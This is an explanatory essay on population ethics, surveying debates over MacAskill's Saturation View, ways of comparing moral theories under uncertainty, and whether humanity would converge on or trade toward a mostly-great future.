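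A reader of Forethought's newsletter questioned how finely we should divide the space. The reader imagined a master of all trades whose life includes friendship, romance, sport, scholarship and art, and asked how much would be missing from a universe of copies of that life. Such a universe would have no monk-like painter devoted to one narrow style. That would be one of countless omissions if we divide the space finely, but if we divide it coarsely, the copied life might already cover most of what matters.

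No observation could settle this, because MacAskill treats the types, distances and sizes, for now, as mathematical structures that produce the theory he wants. He leaves open whether some independent idea of similarity could support them. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a map fitted to a theorist's intuitions will give the results the theorist wants. Someone who considers common-sense utopia nearly ideal could use MacAskill's method to give human-like experience most of the space, which would make the view easygoing about such lives. The narrowness of the target is therefore partly an assumption of the theory.

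As on linear views, the benchmark is demanding only if there is at least a small chance that people will aim very high, which here means exploring far beyond human-like minds. MacAskill's conclusion also assumes that few civilisations will do this by accident.

MacAskill also shapes the space to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population with excellent lives, some large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. He assumes that barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the space, and argues that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, are never barely good. Lammens called the assumption wishful thinking. Another commenter on *The Saturation View* pointed out that lives barely worth living could contain many varied joys, almost cancelled out by equally varied miseries. MacAskill accepts that enough of these lives would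 be better than a population of excellent ones, and doesn't find this repugnant.

### A gain that nobody feels

Elliott Thornley thinks Homogeneity is obviously better than Variety. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, he wrote that moving from Homogeneity to Variety requires making some particular person worse off. We could tell that person that the universe is now more varied, but the change makes no one better off.

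MacAskill replies that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that this pattern doesn't have to be good for anyone in particular. Rejecting all such claims would also rule out valuing art, knowledge or nature for its own sake. He adds that when we choose a varied life over endless repetition of its best moment, we make some moments worse for the sake of the whole. He thinks we can treat different people's lives in the same way. Thornley could answer that a person who chooses a varied life lives all of it, while nobody lives through the whole universe.

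*The Reified Referent*, a later post in support of Thornley, describes two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In the first world, one person has a foot massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In the second, both have the meal. The massage and the meal are equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer one world, yet on the Saturation View the first is better. A commenter replied that exact copies raise the same difficulty for Thornley's side. Copies of an experience feel the same from the inside, so it is not clear who benefits when we add a second.

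The dispute is about whether one world can be better than another without being better for anyone. People who agree with Thornley have no reason to accept the Saturation View, but they can still doubt that good futures are common. On the total view, the best future might be the monoculture MacAskill wants to avoid, and few civilisations would fill the reachable universe with it by accident.

### Suffering and inequality

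If there is a limit to how bad suffering can be in each region, further suffering of a familiar kind hardly counts. A tiny new joy can then outweigh a vast amount of extra torture, as it can on other views that limit the badness of bads and count them separately from goods. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and thinks the strongest argument against his view is how it handles very bad worlds.

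MacAskill replies that every theory with a floor has a similar problem if it maximises expected value, and that removing the floor would bring back fanaticism about suffering. He would rather set the floor so low that further suffering counts for little only once there are astronomical numbers of near-copies. A floor that low also answers a worry raised on LessWrong that the similar lives of factory-farmed animals would count for too little, since tens of billions of animals a year would come nowhere near filling a region. Tobias Häberli replies on the Forum that the Repugnant Conclusion also involves enormous numbers, so MacAskill cannot use such cases against the total view while dismissing them when they count against his own.

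The symmetrical version also implies that a hell with many kinds of torture is worse than one with the same amount of a single kind. MacAskill weakly shares this intuition, but one Forum commenter said he wanted less suffering, whatever its kind. MacAskill suggests that people who agree with the commenter could treat all bad experiences as one type. However, all suffering would then share one ceiling, so enough suffering of one kind would make more suffering of any kind count for little. To avoid this, they would need to set the ceiling very high.

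A reader named Vitalik raised a different objection. If a billion people all live similar, moderately good lives, the view might imply that any extra resources should go to one person so that she can become a tycoon, because the world has no tycoons yet. MacAskill agrees that this can happen, but only if the money changes what her life is like, since wellbeing isn't part of an experience's type. If variety stays the same, inequality is never an improvement. He also prefers to apply the view to experiences instead of whole lives, because otherwise it would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary lives.

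### An infinite universe

On the Saturation View, flourishing aliens only reduce the value humanity can add if their experiences resemble ours. But if the universe is infinite and varied enough, every possible kind of experience may already exist infinitely many times. Every region would then be full, and nothing we did could make the world better or worse, not even murder, as one newsletter reader complained.

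Forethought's draft accepts that we may well live in such a world. MacAskill prefers to solve this by measuring the current in each region with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities. A full region then always has an infinitely small amount of room left, so another good experience still improves the world slightly.

This restores a ranking of our options, but it removes most of the reason to value variety in what we add. Suppose every region already holds a million units. Putting ten more units into one region is worth only about 0.001% less than putting one unit into each of ten regions, and the difference shrinks as the regions fill. If all regions are equally full and the amounts in them are infinite, the value of what humanity adds is almost exactly proportional to the wellbeing it creates, as on the total view. The best thing for humanity to add would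 then again be a monoculture of the most efficient minds. MacAskill could avoid this by applying the view only to what humanity creates, but he would then face the objections to difference-making views.

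## Acting when unsure whether the fussy or the easygoing view is right

Someone who has weighed the arguments about linear value and ceilings may well still be unsure which view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that she can't settle what common-sense utopia is worth just by averaging the views, giving each the weight she thinks it deserves. The average also depends on how she compares the stakes on one view with the stakes on another.

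In one example, a person splits her credence (degree of belief) equally among three utilitarian views. The unbounded view puts no limit on how good or bad a future can be. The ceiling-and-floor view limits both, and the ceiling-only view limits only how good it can be.

| | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
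| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.533. Guaranteeing it would be as good as a 53.3% chance of the best future and extinction otherwise (the essay's text gives 54%). By this measure, common-sense utopia only just counts as mostly great.

### Why the average is arbitrary

The numbers in each column come from comparing gambles, which shows how large one difference in value is relative to another on the same view but doesn't supply a unit that different views share. We could multiply every number in the unbounded column by 10,000, and the view would still rank every gamble as before. The combined value of common-sense utopia would then be (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.87, and that of the best future (10,000 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 3,334. Common-sense utopia would fall from 53% of the value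 of the best future to less than 0.03%, even though the person hasn't changed her mind about anything.

Greaves and Ord give a smaller example in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*. Four people could live at a wellbeing level of 50, or sixteen people at 25. The larger population is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view, so with equal credence in each view, its expected value seems higher by 87.5. But if we multiply the average view's numbers by a million, which is just as legitimate, the smaller population comes out far better.

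Some philosophers conclude that comparisons of value between theories are nearly always meaningless. John Broome, quoted in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord 2020), thinks that each theory of population has its own units for the value of a change, and that these units may not be comparable. If he is right, expected value can rarely help someone who is uncertain about value itself. Anyone who still wants to average the views needs a rule for putting them on a common scale.

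### One choice under three rules

Moorhouse and MacAskill test some rules on a choice between two options.

| | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

We can calculate each option's value on each view if we treat eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

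| | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused option | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999.3 |

The fixed-endpoint rule sets extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view, so we can average the values that different views give a future without rescaling them.

The variance rule divides each view's values by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) before averaging across views, so that the values of possible futures are equally spread out on every view. Calculating the standard deviation requires a prior, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible futures that we fix in advance. Suppose the prior gives 20% to the best future, 40% to common-sense utopia, 39% to extinction and 1% to the worst future. The standard deviation is then about 0.42 on the unbounded view, 0.45 on the ceiling-and-floor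 view and 995 on the ceiling-only view.

The pairwise rule links two views through something on which they seem to agree. The unbounded and ceiling-only views both count every additional bad in full, so Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that these two views agree about how bad the worst future is. The two views with a ceiling differ only about bad futures, so they should agree about how good the best future is. These links multiply the unbounded column by 10,000 and leave the other columns unchanged.

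| Rule | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed endpoints | 0.53 | −333 |
| Equal variance | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Pairwise | 167 | 1,667 |

The units differ from row to row, so we can only compare numbers within a row. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the same pattern using their own numerical assumptions. The safety-focused option wins overwhelmingly with fixed endpoints and very narrowly with equal variance, while the pairwise rule strongly favours the upside-focused option.

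### How much depends on the worst future

With fixed endpoints, the result comes almost entirely from the −10,000 in the ceiling-only column. On that view, a 10% chance of dystopia lowers expected value by 1,000 units, and no future is good enough to make up for it. If the worst future were only −3 on that view, the upside-focused option would score slightly higher. With the −10,000, the chance of dystopia would have to fall from 10% to about one in 20,000 for the upside-focused option to score higher.

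Under the variance rule, replacing −10,000 with −10 million makes almost no difference, because the spread of values on the ceiling-only view grows in proportion. The prior probability of the worst future matters much more. If we raise it from 1% to 10% and reduce the probability of extinction by the same amount, the scores become 0.45 for the safety-focused option and 0.58 for the upside-focused one. Oddly, a prior that makes terrible futures more likely gives more reason to choose the option that risks dystopia, even though the risks of both options are unchanged.

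Under the pairwise rule, making the worst future worse on the ceiling-only view helps the upside-focused option, because it scales up every value on the unbounded view, including that of the best future. The important assumption is that, on the unbounded view, the worst future is only as bad as the best is good. If it were four times as bad, the safety-focused option would win.

More generally, when common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing on the combined scale, the two options tie if the worst future is about 6.5 times as bad as the best is good. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that under moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering deserve roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. If the worst future contains as much bad as the best contains good, either option could be better, because 6.5 falls within that range.

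### The argument from cosmology

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the fixed-endpoint rule because of what it implies about discoveries in astronomy. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. This made the best feasible future over a billion times better on an unbounded view, but almost no better on a view with a low ceiling.

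Suppose a person who gives some credence to each view is deciding whether to save a city. If the best future must be worth 1 on each view, the news from astronomy reduces the city's value on the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it was. That view would then hardly affect her decision, although nothing about the city has changed. Rules that equalise the distance from the worst future to the best across views, or from the worst future to extinction, have the same flaw.

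This argument is convincing for choices whose effects have a known size. It is weaker for a choice between extinction and the best future, because the fixed-endpoint rule gives the unbounded view the same weight in that choice however large the universe is. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that rescaling views separately for each decision can lead us to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. That is a good reason to want one scale for every decision, instead of using the rule only for choices between whole futures. Fixed endpoints don't provide a sensible scale for every decision.

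The pairwise rule withstands the argument because it sets a common scale using bads of a given size, about which the views agree. The variance rule does so only if the prior stays fixed when new evidence arrives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a "fundamental prior", the probabilities a person would start with before looking at any evidence, so no discovery can change the scale.

### The case for giving views equal say

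Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend the variance rule with a *principle of equal say*, which requires that views with equal credence have equal influence on our decisions. They represent a view as a point in space, with one coordinate for the value of each option. Views on which all options are equally good lie along a line and have no influence on any decision. A view has more influence the further it lies from that line, and this distance is proportional to the view's standard deviation. Giving every view the same variance therefore places them all at the same distance from the line.

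This depends on measuring distance in the ordinary way. Another natural measure leads to a rule that gives every view the same range from worst to best, which has some strange results. For example, Sophie might have 99% credence in a utilitarian view whose limits are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family with a lie. Under this rule, the lie is as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she must tell the truth. She would have to do so even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

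Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also derive the variance rule from an argument about voting, in which a slight increase in our credence in any view should improve our decisions by the same expected amount, as measured by that view's standards. They conclude that the variance rule is the best *statistical* rule, but they don't argue that statistical rules are better than other methods. They disagree among themselves about whether giving each view equal say has any bearing on how the stakes really compare. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator on the project writes that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

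### Do fussy views deserve more weight?

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the variance and pairwise rules are the most plausible of their kinds, and that under both rules the difference between extinction and the best future is greatest on the unbounded view. They conclude that unbounded views should count for more when we choose between futures better than extinction, and that the fairest ways of combining the views are therefore themselves fussy.

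The strength of this conclusion depends heavily on the rule. Under the pairwise rule, common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.03% of the best future. A future must have almost exactly half of the best future's value on the unbounded view to be mostly great, so the combined scale is practically as demanding as that view alone.

With the variance rule and our prior, common-sense utopia is worth about 0.38. This is less than half mainly because the ceiling-only view has almost no influence over choices between good futures under this rule. The difference between extinction and the best future is 2.4 on the unbounded view, 2.2 on the ceiling-and-floor view and 0.001 on the ceiling-only view. A civilisation that reached the ceiling would need only about 4% of the best future's value on the unbounded view to be mostly great overall. That is far more than common-sense utopia has, but a civilisation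 that used a twentieth of the reachable universe really well would achieve it.

In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention an argument against giving unbounded views more weight. Before we know how large the universe is, someone representing an unbounded view would most want influence in the worlds where we could create the most value, perhaps infinite value. She should be willing to give up nearly all her influence in smaller worlds in exchange, and our world may be one of the smaller ones.

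A fundamental prior can have a similar effect. Suppose it assigns a 1% chance to a universe where the best and worst futures are a million times larger than in ours. The standard deviation on the unbounded view then becomes about 100,000 times larger, so after rescaling, anything we do in our universe matters about 100,000 times less on that view. The variance rule would then favour easygoing views in our universe, which is the opposite of what Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude.

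### When the largest stakes decide everything

Someone who is almost sure that value has a low ceiling may still have to act as if it didn't. Greaves and Ord show that in several kinds of choice, as the number of lives at stake grows, averaging the views leads us to do what the total view or a critical-level view recommends, even if we have little credence in either. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, the pairwise rule favours the upside-focused option as long as the person has more than about 8% credence in the unbounded view and splits the rest equally among the other views. If the only other view she considers is the ceiling-and-floor view, a credence of 1 in 32,000 in the unbounded view is enough.

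Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that this is fanaticism again, with improbable moral theories in place of improbable events. Adopting a ceiling doesn't prevent it, because the stakes of an unbounded theory can outweigh everything else for anyone who gives that theory any credence.

Baker adds that for any moral theory we can describe an *amplification*, a theory that gives the same verdicts but on which everything matters more. This also weakens the case for fussy views, because an easygoing view can also have the large stakes that would let a fussy view win. Suppose the person has 1% credence in a version of the ceiling-and-floor view on which everything matters ten million times as much. The safety-focused option is better by 0.17 on the ordinary version, so the amplified version adds 0.01 × 10,000,000 × 0.17 = 17,000 in that option's favor. This outweighs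 the upside-focused option's lead of 1,500 under the pairwise rule.

Equal say prevents this but creates a different problem. Baker imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duty to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, she should give much more to charity than to bowling because much more is at stake if Singer is right. Giving the two views equal say removes that reason. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues can reply that they equalise views across all decisions together, so a particular decision can still matter far more on one view than on another. But their rule still excludes the possibility that morality as a whole is more demanding on Singer's view. They also report the objection that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so a view with low stakes should count for less.

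### Deciding without a common scale

We can avoid comparing stakes by acting on whichever view we find most credible, an approach known as My Favourite Theory. It isn't fanatical, but Greaves and Ord point out that a person's favourite theory might have only 10% of her credence, and she would have to follow it even if she were 90% sure that another option was much better. The result also depends on how we count theories. If she has 34% credence in the unbounded view and 33% in each of the two views with a ceiling, she must choose the upside-focused option. But if she counts those two views as versions of one theory, she must choose the safety-focused option.

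Another approach is to imagine a moral parliament, where each view has delegates in proportion to its credence. In a simple vote with equal credences, the safety-focused option would win by two to one. But delegates can bargain. Suppose there is a third option with a 40% chance of the best future, a 45% chance of common-sense utopia and a 15% chance of extinction. On both views with a ceiling, it is worth 0.76, just below the 0.77 of the safety-focused option. On the unbounded view, it is worth 0.40, compared with 0.05 for the safety-focused option. The delegates for the two views with a ceiling could accept the third option in return for a concession on another issue, and nobody would need to compare units of value across views.

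However, a parliament doesn't entirely avoid weighing the views. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that, ties aside, any outcome we can't improve on one view without making it worse on another also maximises some weighted sum of the views. A successful bargain therefore implies an exchange rate between them, which depends on what the delegates would settle for if the talks broke down.

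## Whether people would steer towards a narrow target

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the third essay in the *Better Futures* series, argues that people might reach a mostly-great future through either widespread moral agreement or trade, even if such futures are a narrow target. It gives two examples of narrow targets that have been hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, natural selection has produced wings more than once, though only a tiny fraction of possible genomes produce working ones.

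### The case for optimism

Optimists about convergence often start from the claim that people are badly equipped for moral thinking. Nick Bostrom speculated in *Superintelligence* that the human brain may be so unsuited to philosophy that our greatest philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. Advanced AI could reason much better and settle the factual questions behind many moral disputes. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. With enough computing power, everyone could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. If moral disagreement comes mostly from false beliefs and bad reasoning, these advances should reduce it.

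Yudkowsky, who thinks value is fragile, has suggested that a powerful AI could hit the target by working out what humanity would want if we knew more and thought faster, and then acting on that. Some people who share this hope expect that the same procedure would give the same answers if applied to them alone, because they would want everyone else's wishes to count and the universe has far more resources than they could use for themselves. A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* even thought that a global dictator would have a good chance of discovering what makes the future valuable and bringing it about.

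### What present agreement and past progress show

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought replies that these things help with almost any goal, so the agreement may not last once people have plenty of them and start to pursue rival ideas of wellbeing.

Some of the agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

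People have also done little moral reflection so far, so those whose views are close today could drift apart as they reflect more. A footnote in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time. A hundred times as much reflection would then leave them, on average, ten times as far apart. But the model assumes that nothing pulls people towards the truth, which optimists deny, so it gives no reason to think that people will drift apart.

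Past moral progress is a second reason for hope, but our approval of past changes may be weak evidence that they were progress. The World Values Survey finds that as societies grow richer, they tend to move from traditional values towards secular ones that emphasise self-expression. We naturally approve of this shift, since our own values came out of the same process. Forethought compares us to someone on a beach who feels lucky because the setting sun's reflection forms a line pointing straight at her, though it would do so wherever she stood.

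The trend may also have causes that will not continue. If liberal values spread because they helped industrial economies grow, they may lose that advantage when human labour no longer has economic value. If they spread because the countries that industrialised first happened to hold them, different values could have spread instead. Or trade and the fear of war may have rewarded countries for resembling one another. The trend is also uncertain. Forethought cites a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which found that over forty years Western countries had become more accepting of things like divorce and homosexuality, while acceptance in Africa and Asia had stayed level or fallen. Forethought says it has not vetted the study.

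On some views there has been less progress than we tend to think. If American women had kept having four children each, as they did until the late nineteenth century, the country would now have over a billion people. A total utilitarian might regard the absence of those extra people as an enormous loss. And much of the progress that did occur came from people who protested and went on strike on their own behalf. Chickens and people who never exist cannot do that.

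### Wanting the good as such

Even if people agreed about what was best, they would also have to want it. Philosophers distinguish two motives for doing good. Alice may fight poverty because she cares about the poor, in which case she would continue even if she learned that something else was better. Or she may fight it because she wants to do whatever is best, in which case she would switch. Philosophers call the second motive wanting the good *de dicto*. Some consider it a kind of fetish and think a decent person cares about people directly. Forethought answers that if the target is narrow, people would hit it only by coincidence unless somebody was trying to find out where it was.

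Few people seem to have this motive today. Someone buying her partner a birthday present may suspect that after endless ethical reflection she would spend the money on strangers, but she buys the present anyway. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and people could use AI advisers in the same way. Even someone willing to listen to a moral argument may not be able to follow it, much as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would have struggled to see why online privacy matters.

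If people are very rich, even a weak motive to do good might be enough. Suppose spending $*x* on herself gives a person √*x* units of satisfaction, and every dollar she spends on doing good gives her 0.001 units. She will spend $250,000 on herself, because beyond that each extra dollar satisfies her more if she spends it on doing good. If she has a billion dollars, more than 99.9% of it goes to good causes.

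This result depends on selfish wants running out, and some may not. A person might value each extra year of bliss, or each extra copy of himself, as much as the last, or simply want more galaxies than his rival. Forethought also points out that billionaires have about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and give away only about $50 billion a year. But they reinvest most of their income, which weakens this evidence. Forethought roughly guesses that giving makes up 20 to 50% of what they spend.

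People might produce what is good without aiming at it, as Adam Smith's butcher and baker provide our dinner out of self-interest. Forethought thinks this could work if pleasure is what matters and if anyone who has a truly good experience comes to recognise it as good. People seeking the best experiences for themselves would then create much of what is valuable. But the best experiences may be available only to minds very unlike ours, and nobody has a self-interested reason to create happy strangers. Useful things such as knowledge may also be good in themselves, but people who value something only for its usefulness tend to produce less of it than people who value it for its own sake, just as someone who reads books to learn from them will own fewer than a collector who wants as many as possible.

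### Whether there are moral facts to converge on

According to moral realism, there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Forethought expects moral beliefs to converge more if realism is true, because everyone can discover the same facts, but it also expects people to be less willing to act on those beliefs. The correct view might strike most people as alien. If believing that something is right always motivates us to some degree, people may choose not to find out what is right, just as we avoid lectures about how much we should give to charity. If it does not, they can accept the correct view without changing what they do.

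Subjectivism has the opposite problem. It holds that what is better from a person's own standpoint is what she prefers, or would prefer after ideal reflection. She has little trouble caring about that, but nothing guarantees that other people's reflections will reach the same conclusions. They may start from different intuitions and give different weight to simplicity, consistency or their original convictions. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. They still have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are the most pleasant and which physical systems produce them with the fewest resources. Forethought compares this to two people picking the same needle from "an astronomical haystack".

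Such a disagreement reduces value only slightly unless the best use of resources is far better than the next-best uses. The pessimistic argument from subjectivism therefore depends on a fat tail, for which the evidence is weak. A subjectivist with an easygoing view does not need convergence.

Some people told Forethought that after reflection they would still want others to get what *they* want. Forethought answers that these people's future selves may differ enormously from their present ones, and compares them to a six-year-old who is sure she and a classmate will be best friends forever. This is a good reply to anyone whose goodwill depends on similarity, but it has less force against someone who wants others to get their way as a matter of fairness, since she never assumed they would resemble her.

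Forethought thinks that if the target is very narrow, humans are unlikely to converge on it unless aliens and AI systems would too. Many people believe humans would converge only with one another, but shared human preferences are too vague to guide everyone to the same tiny target. Anything strong enough to do so, such as a decisive argument or something in the nature of experience, should also influence other minds. The two main possibilities are therefore that almost nobody converges or that very different kinds of beings do.

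Forethought recommends acting mainly on the assumption that convergence is broad, because ordinary good work accomplishes more in that case. This is a reply to the thought that, if almost nobody converges, each of us should seek as much power as possible. Suppose almost nobody converges and someone has a billionth of all power. She might expect the future to achieve a hundred-millionth of what it would if she controlled everything, or about a millionth if she increased her power a hundredfold. If convergence is instead broad, with an 80% chance of survival and an expected value of 0.1 if humanity survives, raising the chance of survival to 80.001% would add just as much. The argument assumes that broad convergence is not too improbable. If it had only a 1% chance, her effect on survival would have to be about a hundred times larger to matter as much as the gain in power.

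### How long reflection would take

Convergence may also take more time than people have. In 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating moral questions for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million (Torges 2026, *How long is the long reflection?*). He expected this period to begin once humanity had reduced the risk of extinction almost to zero (Stocker, *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*). By 2026 Forethought was suggesting that with superintelligent AI this reflection might not take very long, and Torges has the impression that people in the field seriously consider it could take a few weeks or months.

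Torges thinks this mixes up two processes, which he calls learning and becoming. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs, and AI can speed it up enormously. Becoming means changing what we value, and finding out what we would come to value does not make us value it. Suppose a man learns from an AI system that he would give up his desire for revenge if he became a more whole person, but he still wants revenge. He could let the system decide for him, but he would first have to choose between a system that acts on his present values and one that acts on those he would have later. Different ways of simulating his reflection may also produce different answers, and he cannot use the simulations to determine which to trust.

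According to Torges, this kind of change requires experience and practice, so it takes as long as a human life allows. Realism does not remove the difficulty, because a person who learns the moral truth must still come to care about it. His argument seems strongest for people who live at human speed. Someone who became a digital mind running a thousand times faster could live through eighty years of experience in about a month, but she would still have to want to change, and others might refuse to join her.

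Waiting also has drawbacks. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who points out that many small, local choices often add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. If Torges and Hanson are both right, people will probably make some irreversible decisions before they have worked out what they value.

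### Trading with people who disagree

Trade requires much less agreement. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. Forethought thinks that if the target is narrow, the most likely route to a mostly-great future is this kind of trade combined with at least partial convergence.

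The largest gains come from trade between an easygoing view and a linear one. Suppose there are 20 billion reachable galaxies, and 99% of people have an easygoing view. They place 99.9% of the possible value on turning the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and 0.1% on all the other galaxies combined. The remaining 1% have a linear view on which every galaxy counts equally. Each group starts with a claim to its proportional share of everything, and places no value on what the other group does with its share. The minority then trades its claim to the Milky Way for all the other galaxies.

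| | Value before the trade | Value after the trade |
|---|---|---|
| By the majority's standards | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| By the minority's standards | 0.01 | almost 1 |

In this model the minority can acquire all the distant galaxies if its share of the claims is larger than the weight the majority places on those galaxies. In this example, a minority of just over 0.1% would be enough. Forethought considers minorities as small as one person in a million, but a minority that small could acquire only about a thousandth of the distant galaxies. To acquire them all, it would need a majority that placed a thousand times less weight on them.

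The majority might also drive a harder bargain and demand most of the distant galaxies as well, since the minority gains from any deal that gives it noticeably more than its original 1%. Both sides could therefore do well from trade, but how well each does depends on the bargaining.

People with different linear views have less to gain from trading with each other. A hedonist and someone who values wisdom might create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each starts with half the galaxies, enough to achieve 50% of the possible value on their own view. If filling all the galaxies with such beings would achieve 80% on each view, both gain from the compromise. If it would achieve only 40%, they would do better to use their halves separately. Each linear view probably has a very specific best use of resources, so Forethought doubts that a good compromise would usually exist. Similarity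 between views can even make trade harder. People who worship different gods may both want the same temple, while an environmentalist may be happy to let either of them have it.

Much therefore depends on how many people with linear views hold the correct one. Linear views are rare now and unusually common among altruists, but great wealth or long reflection could lead many others to want as many galaxies as possible, for selfish or ideological reasons. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in *N* is altruistic, altruists will make up about ten in *N* of the people with linear preferences. If the easygoing majority sold its galaxies to people with linear preferences in proportion to their numbers, altruists would get half only if at least one person in twenty was altruistic. For that half to be used according to the correct view, the altruists would also all have to agree on it.

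### Moral public goods

People who mostly want different things might still share some weaker wishes. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. He imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants, where each noble has 10,000 times a peasant's income and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants put together. A coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so he keeps it. If every noble gave a coin, however, each would lose one coin and the peasants would gain a thousand. Each noble would value that benefit at ten times his own cost, so all the nobles could welcome a tax that none of them would pay alone.

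Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to the far future. Suppose ten billion people share $100 trillion equally. They spend money on ordinary comforts, on simulated copies of themselves, and on "consensium", some good that everybody values a little, such as new civilisations of flourishing people. If a person spends *x* dollars on comforts and *y* on copies of herself, and everyone together spends *g* on consensium, her utility is

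u = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

She values a dollar spent on copies of herself five billion times as much as a dollar spent on consensium.

| Who decides | Comforts | Copies of themselves | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | 0 |
| Ten billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
| Ten billion people together | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion |

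By the formula, cooperation raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. The gain depends on there being more than five billion people. With only four billion, even a perfect agreement would allocate nothing to consensium.

Each person would do better still if everyone else paid and she did not, since her utility would then be about 755. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs can fail because one person refuses. If 90% of people signing is enough, each person can hope that the others will sign without her. People could also change their own values in advance, so that they honestly had no wish to contribute. Forethought concludes that the best arrangement may be widely shared power together with a government that can tax people to fund goods they vote for.

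The essay also considers cooperation among beings who make decisions much as we do. If the universe contains vast numbers of them, our choosing consensium is evidence that they choose it too. Someone who bases her decisions on such evidence has no reason to free-ride, and even a dictator who reasons this way might fund consensium. But this argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how closely the decisions match, and the essay's authors disagree about how large the effect would be.

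The result also depends on the form of people's preferences. Most people today seem to give away a roughly fixed share of their money, however much good the money would do. If that continues, cooperation will not increase the share they give. People may also prefer to cooperate in smaller groups. A nationalist who values a dollar spent on his nation a hundred times as much as a dollar spent on consensium would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people.

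If the argument works, a little concern for shared goods is enough, and selfishness is a much smaller obstacle. But people could still share the wrong goals. They might agree to leave much of space as a nature reserve, or to fill it with happy humans even though other kinds of minds could flourish far more. If happy humans produced only 1% of the best value per unit of resources, spending $99 trillion of the $100 trillion on them would still leave the future worth about 0.01.

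### Threats, concentrated power and early lock-in

Bargaining gives people a reason to make threats as well as offers. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. He then either gives up resources for things he thinks worthless or risks her carrying out the threat. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats and use the rest perfectly. If bads weigh the same as goods, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bads weigh a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

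Forethought uses the distinctions between bounded and linear views to estimate where trade could lead to a mostly-great future.

| Correct view | If people carry out some threats | If they carry out none |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, joint aggregation, bads not much weightier than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Ceiling, joint aggregation, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Ceiling, separate aggregation | Unlikely | Likely |
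| Linear | Unlikely without a good compromise, and more so if bads are much weightier | Unlikely without a good compromise |

The optimism about views that aggregate goods and bads separately seems too strong. If the ceiling is low, even a tiny share of bads is ruinous on such a view, so trade would also have to eliminate almost all the suffering that people cause for other reasons. Forethought is unsure whether any legal system could rule out threats in a way every group would accept. Today's laws forbid many kinds of blackmail and extortion, but they do not draw the line where this problem would require.

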